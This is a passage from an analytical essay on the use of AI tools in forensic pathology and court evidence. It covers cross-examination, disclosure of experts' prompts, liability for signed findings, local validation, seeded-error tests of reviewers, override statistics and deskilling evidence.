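A lawyer can always cross-examine a pathologist about what she examined, why she accepted the AI output and what would have changed her mind. But the pathologist cannot explain steps inside the software that its supplier keeps secret. How much this harms the opposing party depends on how much her opinion relies on the output.

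In the carbon monoxide case, the conclusion of poisoning hardly depends on the software's output. It rests on the blood test and the engineer's inspection, either of which a lawyer could challenge, and it would be equally strong without the software.

Suppose instead that a pathologist relies on a neural network's estimate that someone had been dead for five days. She could not usefully explain why the estimate was five. A lawyer could still ask how often the network was wrong on comparable bodies, and good validation might be a fair substitute for an explanation. Papers for a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) raise similar questions under Rule 707, including whether opponents and independent researchers have had enough access to scrutinise the program.

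Without an explanation or validation of an AI tool's results, the other side has nothing to test. In *Abbott v MOD* (2026), an English court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because it was not possible to understand how the tool had reached its results or to examine its workings. The court did not analyse the point in detail, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026), so the decision offers limited guidance for other cases.

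A court can order access to secret source code while keeping it confidential. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court did this for TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. Source code may reveal less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends largely on its training. A defence expert might learn more by running the tool on her own test cases.

If the same version of the model is still available, the office can run the original input again to see whether the output repeats. But even if 20 runs all gave the same cause of death, the model could still give a different answer up to 14 percent of the time, because a model with that rate would produce 20 matching answers in about 5 percent of such tests. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. If that version is no longer available, only the saved output remains, and a court would have good reason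 to give it little weight without other evidence.

Criminal defendants in the United States also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' ability to present an absent analyst's findings through a substitute expert. Prosecutors could have called that analyst to testify, but software cannot testify, so a court may well decide that the right does not extend to its output. The advisory committee similarly thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The reliability test may therefore be a defendant's main protection.

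The best answer to the cross-examination question is that a court can accept an opinion formed with a secret or unrepeatable tool only if something other than the tool's answer supports it, such as evidence from the body or validation on similar cases. A pathologist who has neither should leave the output out of her reasons and disclose that she saw it.

### The case for full disclosure

An expert's prompts can reveal whether she posed an open question or requested a particular conclusion. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion that killed three people, Autenrieth, an engineer serving as an expert for 3M, typed "Show how 3M is 0% at fault" into ChatGPT. Opposing lawyers learned of his AI use from a five-page list of sources among 14,000 pages of documents, and he then handed over about 350 pages of chat history, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use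 Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The jury returned a $61.5 million verdict and assigned 30 percent of the fault to 3M, though nobody can tell how much his AI use affected that result.

His lawyer gave a different account in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. She said that he had reviewed thousands of pages before using AI for formatting, structuring and drafting, and that he had not delegated his opinions to it. A reliably timestamped record of the findings he reached independently before using AI could have supported her account.

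The lawyers might have struggled to prove anything if the list of sources had not surfaced. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that an expert's increased use of the em dash suggested AI had written her report, and the court called this evidence "unimpressive". The other side usually has to depend on the expert's own records.

*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a Connecticut case, tests how much of those records the other side can demand. The foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, and her assistant used OpenAI models to select relevant documents from Shell's files. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts because the selection was part of her method. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls this apparently the first federal decision of its kind. The district court suspended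 the order in June, and it was still suspended in early December.

The foundation argues that Oreskes' team used only search terms, which it has already disclosed, and that she read every document the AI found. But reading those documents cannot show what the software wrongly left out. Her assistant did not keep a complete log. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), a commentary on the case, notes that Microsoft, whose cloud service hosted the models, might have temporary copies, and that the foundation may have to ask for them. The foundation also objects on procedural grounds that Shell never formally requested the prompts, so the district court could cancel the order without deciding whether such prompts are open to disclosure.

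The argument for disclosure is even stronger in criminal cases. US prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that favours the accused. In the invented stairs case, the pathologist found that someone had compressed the woman's neck, while the AI draft attributed her death to an accidental fall. If prosecutors charged the husband, his lawyers should see that draft. The state could argue that the draft was plainly wrong, but it should do so in front of the defence, particularly if the same office relies on the tool in other cases.

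Suppliers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the most capable forensic tools are proprietary, and that a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require their error rates, training data and validation studies. The objection is reasonable for source code but less so for error rates, because a supplier that wants courts to rely on its product should expect to publish how often it fails. A confidentiality order can protect much of the other information. An office can also avoid the dispute by buying only tools whose suppliers agree to disclosure in advance.

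Workload is a more serious objection. Disclosure takes time, a public defender may have nobody who can interpret 350 pages of chat history, and a wealthy party could use endless requests to delay a case. Commentators on Rule 707 warned that its need for technical experts would favour richer parties, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Staged disclosure would reduce the burden:

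1. The expert serves the short audit record with her report in every case.
2. The other side gets the full inputs, prompts and outputs on request.
3. A judge decides whether anyone needs the source code or training data.

Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy. This objection to disclosure has some force for an expert hired by one party, but little for a medical examiner, who is supposed to investigate for the public and should have no litigation strategy to protect. Ontario's draft rules for civil cases, as Wilbur describes them, let the judge decide whether prompts must be disclosed, but an expert who withholds them risks having the evidence excluded. The committee expected revised text in November 2026.

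Mandatory disclosure may also lead experts to keep no logs. A court could discourage this by giving an opinion less weight when the record is missing. That would be harsh on a pathologist whose supplier deleted the data without telling her, so the judge should ask who controlled the logs before deciding whom to blame.

### Who answers for a signed finding

Someone has to take responsibility for an expert opinion. Mondaq's *Expert Reports Generated By Artificial Intelligence Are Prone To Being Ignored* reports that in *Shirran*, a 2026 case about spiders in a Canadian apartment, a tribunal gave AI-generated opinions no weight because expert evidence must come from a known individual with known qualifications. A pathologist's signature on an AI draft supplies the name and the qualifications, but it does not prove that she checked the draft.

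In *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026), an English family case, a social worker acting as an expert said she had reviewed, amended and verified everything in her reports. But two of them still contained comments from Microsoft Copilot, the AI tool she had used, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She later told the court that AI had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions were hers. The court gave her evidence no significant weight, partly because it also lacked rigour and clarity. The court also accepted that using AI for transcription or spelling carries much less risk.

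Her evidence lost its weight even though the court did not hold that AI had invented her conclusions. *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* (Riley, 2026) reports another case, in which a federal judge in Washington state found that an expert had destroyed his credibility with false AI-generated citations, and disposed of the lawsuit. In a death investigation, the consequence could be worse, since a careless AI-assisted report might discredit a correct finding of homicide.

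Others may share responsibility for a mistake with the person who signed. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the English health service, and Weightmans cites its guidance that existing negligence principles still apply when clinicians use AI. Providers and clinicians remain responsible for safe care, and manufacturers may be responsible for harm from defective products. This guidance concerns patients, but a similar division of responsibility makes sense for forensic work.

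Suppose a detector starts missing skull fractures after its supplier updates it. The supplier is responsible if it introduced the fault or failed to tell customers about the change. The institute is responsible if it received the notice and kept using the software without testing the new version. The pathologist is responsible if she signed her report without opening the scan. All three could be at fault, and one failure does not excuse the others. If the institute gave her no access to the original scan, it should bear much more of the blame, but she should still have refused to sign or stated the limitation in her report.

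The audit record helps to locate the failure, but it cannot prove that someone read a scan properly. A pathologist who opened a scan of 1,500 images for 20 seconds did not read it properly in that session, but 20 minutes would not prove that she did, because she may have been doing something else while it was open. A court can learn more by asking her to open the scan, find the fracture and explain why she accepted or rejected the software's answer. Someone who reviewed the case should be able to do that with her notes in front of her, even years later.

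## Testing the tool and its reviewers

A complete record of AI use shows how an office reached a particular finding, but not how often its findings are wrong. Measuring the software's accuracy and the pathologist's competence separately does not show this either, because their combined error rate depends on whether they fail on the same cases and on what the pathologist does when the software disagrees with her.

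Suppose a pathologist misses 10 percent of brain haemorrhages on scans, and so does her software. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 1 percent. If they missed the same haemorrhages, together they would still miss 10 percent, and the software would not help her find any more.

In practice, the tool's mistakes overlap with the reviewer's. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three haemorrhage detectors on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 of the 176 haemorrhages. One detector found 64 percent of all the haemorrhages, so it should have found about 15 of those 24 if its mistakes were unrelated to the radiologist's, but it found only 3. The best detector found 90 percent overall but only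 17 of the 24, instead of the expected 22 or so. Multiplying the separate miss rates predicts that this detector and the radiologist would both miss 1.3 percent of haemorrhages, but they both missed 4 percent.

Even an error rate of 4 percent for the pair is optimistic. The radiologists never saw the detectors' output, so Järlevi and colleagues calculated the combined result by assuming that a radiologist would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one. The experts in the experiments described earlier did neither. The researchers also did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three detectors had called clear, so any scan with a haemorrhage that everyone missed was counted as clear.

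An office therefore needs to test the software on its own cases, test its reviewers on cases where the software is wrong, and check a sample of the findings they sign. Below, the evidence on rib fractures is forensic, while the evidence on emergency head scans and colonoscopy is clinical. The offices in the worked examples are invented, and the limits suggested for them are starting points rather than established standards.

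### Local validation

Local validation means testing a tool on the kind of material the office handles. *Automatic rib fracture detection on postmortem CT data using deep learning* (Lopez-Melia, Magnin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Geneva, shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained the same type of network twice to find rib fractures, once on 420 scans of living patients and once on 30 post-mortem scans. The network trained on living patients found 77.0 percent of the fractures in other patients' scans, but 19.8 percent of those in 19 post-mortem scans. The network trained on post-mortem scans found 70.2 percent in the same 19 scans. These figures are averages over several settings, from few false alarms to many.

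The researchers identified some of the reasons. Patients raise their arms for a chest scan, but most of the dead lie with their hands on the chest or abdomen. As a result, the network trained on patients mistook finger joints for broken ribs. It also marked heart-monitor cables, breathing tubes and zips as fractures. Gas in the tissues and different scanner settings may have contributed.

Part of the drop could come from the scoring, which counts a box as wrong if it overlaps too little with the reference. The radiologists who annotated the patients' scans drew much larger areas around each fracture, so the network trained on those scans learned to draw large boxes. But box size is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because the mismatch should hurt both networks, and the one trained on scans of the dead still found 61.5 percent of the fractures in living patients.

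The better network's 70.2 percent comes from a test that included only adults, one scanner and bodies with little decomposition, so it does not show how the network would perform on a child or a body found after three weeks. Lopez-Melia and colleagues separately tested one very badly injured body, in which the better network found 18 of 79 rib fractures.

The correct answers in a validation, known as the reference standard, should come from people who have not seen the AI output. In Geneva, a radiologist first marked the fractures listed in the forensic reports. The team then ran an early version of the network on all 50 scans, including those later used for testing, and the radiologist added fractures the reports had missed. Of the 698 fractures in the final list, 34 came from the network's suggestions. This small share still favours the software, because a faint fracture was more likely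 to be listed if the network had found it.

*Reliability of Antemortem CT Scan Findings as an Adjunct to Autopsy*, a study of 55 fatal head injuries in India that involved no AI, used a safer method, in which a forensic expert recorded the bleeding at autopsy without knowing what the earlier CT scan had shown. An office validating a haemorrhage detector could likewise hide the detector's output until the pathologist has finished.

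The office should test consecutive cases, including the awkward ones, and count misses and false alarms separately for decomposed bodies, for children and for each scanner. For injury photographs, it should also count them by skin tone, because a good overall figure can hide failures on one group, as it did for the bruise detector described earlier. The camera alone can also affect accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that had an AUC of 0.978 on scanner images of 100 slides of thyroid cells, but 0.895 on smartphone images of the same slides. Varying the colours in its training images raised the smartphone figure to 0.960.

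If 5 percent of bodies have the injury, 1,000 consecutive cases include only about 50 injuries, too few to measure the software's detection rate precisely. If the software finds 45 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 78 to 97 percent. An office can narrow that range by adding older cases with known injuries. But it can't use the enlarged sample to estimate how many flags will be correct, because that sample has a higher share of injuries than ordinary casework.

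Regulatory clearance does not remove the need for testing. All three detectors in Stockholm had clearance in Europe and the United States, yet two missed more than a third of the haemorrhages. Across 32 published studies of commercial haemorrhage software, sensitivity ranged from 68.2 to 99.7 percent, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*.

### Why most flags can be false

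A detector's sensitivity is the share of injured bodies it flags, and its specificity is the share of uninjured bodies it leaves unflagged. As the hypothermia example showed, the chance that a flag is correct depends on both figures and on prevalence, the share of bodies that have the injury.

Suppose an office runs a detector on 1,000 cases, 5 percent of which have the injury, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent:

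| | Injury | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct. A pathologist who has dismissed six false flags in a row may reasonably start to expect the seventh to be false too, even though about 32 percent of the flags are real.

Published tests often use samples in which injuries are far more common than in casework. In the haemorrhage study described earlier, *Automated detection of fatal cerebral haemorrhage in postmortem CT data* (Zirn, Scheurer and Lenz, 2024), 36 of the 81 scans showed a fatal haemorrhage. At that prevalence, 88 percent of the flags from a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would be correct, even though it would be no better than the detector in the table. The uninjured cases in such studies can also be unusually easy to classify.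 A 2026 update on the field, *Forensic neuropathology*, describes a review that found only six AI studies of head injury. The update calls it unsurprising that the networks in those studies could separate fatal head injuries from uninjured cases.

Small differences in specificity matter a great deal when an injury is rare. In Stockholm, where 4.5 percent of scans showed a haemorrhage, the best detector had a specificity of 99.0 percent, and 20 percent of its flags were false. The worst had a specificity of 97.2 percent, and almost half of its flags were false.

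False flags take time, but a reviewer can find and dismiss them. The five missed injuries are more dangerous. A reviewer who checks only the 140 flagged cases will find none of them, however skilled she is. Someone has to examine the 860 unflagged cases, which contain one missed injury for every 172 cases. Checking a random 100 of them would not be enough, because that sample has a 54 percent chance of including none of the five.

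The reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases can therefore be misleading. Even if she judged all 140 correctly, the office would still miss 10 percent of the injuries. If nobody can read every scan, the office should describe the software as a way to add findings and should not report an unflagged case as showing no injury.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Validation measures how often the software is wrong, but not whether a reviewer would notice. An office can test this by planting a known wrong AI output, called a seeded error, in a test case. For example, it could take a closed case in which dissection confirmed a broken rib, delete the software's mark from that rib, and ask a pathologist who has never seen the case to review the scan.

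Seeded errors belong only in closed or simulated cases. If a reviewer accepted one in a live file, a false finding could reach a family, a detective or a court before anyone corrected it. Even if she caught it, the record would contain a false output that the office had planted, and the office would have to explain this to the defence. The office should also keep test files on a separate system, so that nobody mistakes them for casework.

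The most realistic errors are those that the software made during local validation. The office should use several types, because a pathologist may be good at spotting one and poor at another:

- a false mark, such as a finger joint labelled as a broken rib;
- a missing mark on a real injury;
- a summary that omits the one statement about restraint;
- a draft that turns "no loss of consciousness" into "loss of consciousness";
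- a plausible but wrong cause of death, with citations to real pages.

Most of the test cases should contain correct output. Otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything, and would probably be more suspicious than she is in real casework. The reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which cases contain errors. They should also have their usual screens and workload, because a pathologist who catches every error on a quiet afternoon may miss some when 40 drafts are waiting.

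Someone other than the reviewers' line manager should keep the test answers. If reviewers expect to be punished for each mistake, they have a reason to share the answers with colleagues, and the office will learn little from the test.

### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a pathologist reviews 30 seeded errors and accepts none of them. Her true acceptance rate may still be well above zero, because she could have been lucky. If she accepts a share *p* of errors in the long run, the chance that she accepts none in *n* independent trials is:

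(1 − p)ⁿ

If a reviewer accepts no errors in *n* trials, the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with that score is about 3/*n*. At that rate, a perfect score would have about a 5 percent chance of occurring. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no accepted errors in 30 trials, the true rate could still be about 10 percent. With none in 60, it could be about 5 percent, and lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 trials with no accepted errors. A single accepted error in 30 trials raises the limit from about 10 to about 15 percent.

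These numbers are hard for a small office to reach. If one test case in six contains an error, a test with 30 errors needs 180 cases. At 20 minutes per case, each pathologist would spend 60 hours on the test.

An office with three pathologists could test each of them on ten errors and combine the results. If they caught all 30 errors, that would suggest that the office as a whole accepts no more than about 10 percent of such errors. But each pathologist's own rate could still be as high as 26 percent, so one careless reviewer could easily go unnoticed. If all three review the same ten cases, the result is weaker still, because the test covers only ten different errors.

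Small tests are much better at exposing poor review than at proving good review. A pathologist who accepts 30 percent of errors has a 97 percent chance of accepting at least one in ten trials. If she accepts 10 percent, the chance is 65 percent. An office with few pathologists can therefore run ten trials a year to look for serious problems, as long as it does not present a clean result as proof of safety. Several offices could also share a library of test cases, which would reduce preparation and give each pathologist cases she has never handled.

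### Calculating adoption and resistance

An office can use the log of first and final findings to calculate the two measures of reliance introduced earlier, adoption of correct advice (RAIR) and resistance to incorrect advice (RSR). The calculation also requires the correct answer for each case, so closed cases and seeded tests are the best sources of data.

Suppose a pathologist completes 200 test cases. The office sorts them by whether her first finding and the AI output were right:

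| First finding | AI output | Cases | Right final findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |

RAIR uses only the second row, where she changed to the right answer in 14 of 20 cases, so her RAIR is 70 percent. RSR uses only the third row, where she kept the right answer in 12 of 18 cases, so her RSR is 67 percent. Her overall accuracy rose from 84 percent to 88 percent with the software, although she abandoned six right answers because of it.

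The office should publish counts as well as percentages. With only 18 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for her RSR runs from about 41 to 87 percent, so the office could not tell whether she was better or worse than a colleague who scored 55. Even the 48 such cases that Chanda and colleagues recorded gave an interval from 51 to 78 percent.

As in the lung trial, the cases in which she and the software were both wrong (12, in the fourth row) outnumbered those in which she gave up a right answer (six). The office should look at what those 12 cases have in common, such as decomposition or a particular type of fracture, and send similar cases for another test or to a second pathologist.

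### What a low override rate means

Offices often count overrides, the cases in which a reviewer rejects or changes the AI output. The count is easy to produce but hard to interpret. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs, and each overrides 20, all of them wrong:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs signed | 0 | 80 |

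Two offices could have the same override rate of 2 percent even if Office A has good software and careful reviewers, while Office B has poor software and reviewers who miss four errors out of five. A high rate would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from bad software or from a pathologist who distrusts good software.

Blind second readings can distinguish the two offices. Each office draws a random sample of its signed cases, including those the software did not flag. A second pathologist examines the original evidence without seeing the AI output, the first finding or the signed report. In a sample of 100 cases from each office, the second pathologist would expect to find about eight errors from Office B and none from Office A. A sample of 30 cases from Office B would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one error.

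The second reader can also be wrong, and the Maryland audit showed that experts disagree even without AI. The office therefore needs a baseline rate of disagreement. It could include some cases that pathologists signed before the software arrived, without telling the second reader which ones they are. If second readers disagree with 5 percent of the older findings and 13 percent of the AI-assisted ones, the office should investigate the difference. Where possible, tissue, toxicology or a third pathologist should settle each disagreement.

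The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the cases, they may pick those they remember checking well, and if the sample includes only the cases where the software was least confident, nobody will discover its confident mistakes. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used a random selection of head scans to audit a haemorrhage detector at a UK company that reads scans for 44 hospitals. But four of the seven authors worked for the detector's maker. A forensic office would do better to have someone with no stake in the software draw the sample and judge the results.

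An office can use review time to decide where to look first. It could compare how long each pathologist spends on a type of case before and after adopting the software. If a pathologist's time halves and she now almost never overrides the software, she may have learned to trust a good tool or stopped checking it. The office should then draw more of her cases for blind reading.

### Updates and suspension

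A new version of the software can be as accurate overall as the old one and still make different mistakes. Suppose each version gets 20 of 200 test cases wrong, but only eight of those cases are wrong in both. The new version then makes 12 errors that the reviewers have never seen, and their experience with the old version may give them false confidence about those cases.

The office should keep a fixed set of closed cases, run every new version of the software on them before using it in casework, and compare the results case by case. The supplier should not have these cases, because it could train the software on them. The office should run the same test when it adopts a new scanner, camera or staining method, since each changes the software's input. If the new version makes new kinds of errors, the office should also write new seeded errors for its reviewers.

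The office should decide in advance what will make it stop using the software. If it waits for a problem, the people deciding may have a backlog to clear and a contract to defend. The duty to suspend in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, described earlier, sets no numerical limit. Reasonable triggers for a forensic office might include:

- the supplier changes the version without notice;
- the software stops saving its output;
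- a wrong AI output reaches a signed finding in a homicide, a child's death or a death in custody;
- blind readers disagree with AI-assisted findings clearly more often than with the baseline;
- the software misses more injuries than local validation predicted.

The last trigger needs a numerical limit, and any limit is a compromise between false alarms and failing to notice that the software has become less accurate. Suppose validation put the miss rate at 10 percent, and the office decides to suspend the software if it misses at least five of the next 20 injuries. If the software has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is only 4 percent. But if its miss rate has doubled to 20 percent, the office has only a 37 percent chance of noticing. Lowering the limit to four misses raises the chance of noticing to 59 percent and the chance of a false alarm to 13 percent.

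The lower limit is probably better for an office that can work without the software, because the only harm from a false alarm is some lost time. Even then, detection will be slow. If 5 percent of bodies have the injury, the office will need about 400 cases to see 20 injuries, which could take a year. Running the fixed set every month would reveal a change in the software much sooner, but it would not reveal a change in the bodies arriving at the mortuary.

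When an office suspends a tool, it should re-examine the cases signed since the tool last passed a test. Frequent testing leaves fewer cases to re-examine.

### Loss of skill

An office can suspend its software safely only if its pathologists can still do the work unaided. The best-known evidence that they might lose this ability comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

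The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. This adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

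With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. Someone who compared only the months after the AI's introduction would conclude that it had raised detection by about three points. But even with the AI, detection was lower than in the endoscopists' earlier work, though that difference was not statistically significant. A forensic office should therefore measure its pathologists' unaided accuracy before it installs a tool, because a later comparison could make the tool look better than it is.

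The study was observational, so it does not prove that the AI caused the decline. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this sharp increase in workload might explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after adjustment, and that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, as would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous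 kind, did not change.

Later work has not confirmed the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3 percent before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among the inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. But the difference between this group's rates before and after the AI almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

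The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors also includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced, but the doctors' growing experience over the study's three years could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

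Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but unproven risk for forensic pathologists, and an office should monitor it. Because each pathologist records an independent first finding before she sees the AI output, the office can continually track how well she works without it. If her first findings become less accurate over several months on similar cases, the office should reduce her use of the software and find out why.

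Recording a first finding may not be enough to preserve the skill, though. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection was lower in months when they still performed almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. A pathologist who knows that the software will check a scan after her may search it less thoroughly. An office can test for this by giving her two similar sets of closed cases and telling her that the software will check her findings in only one set.
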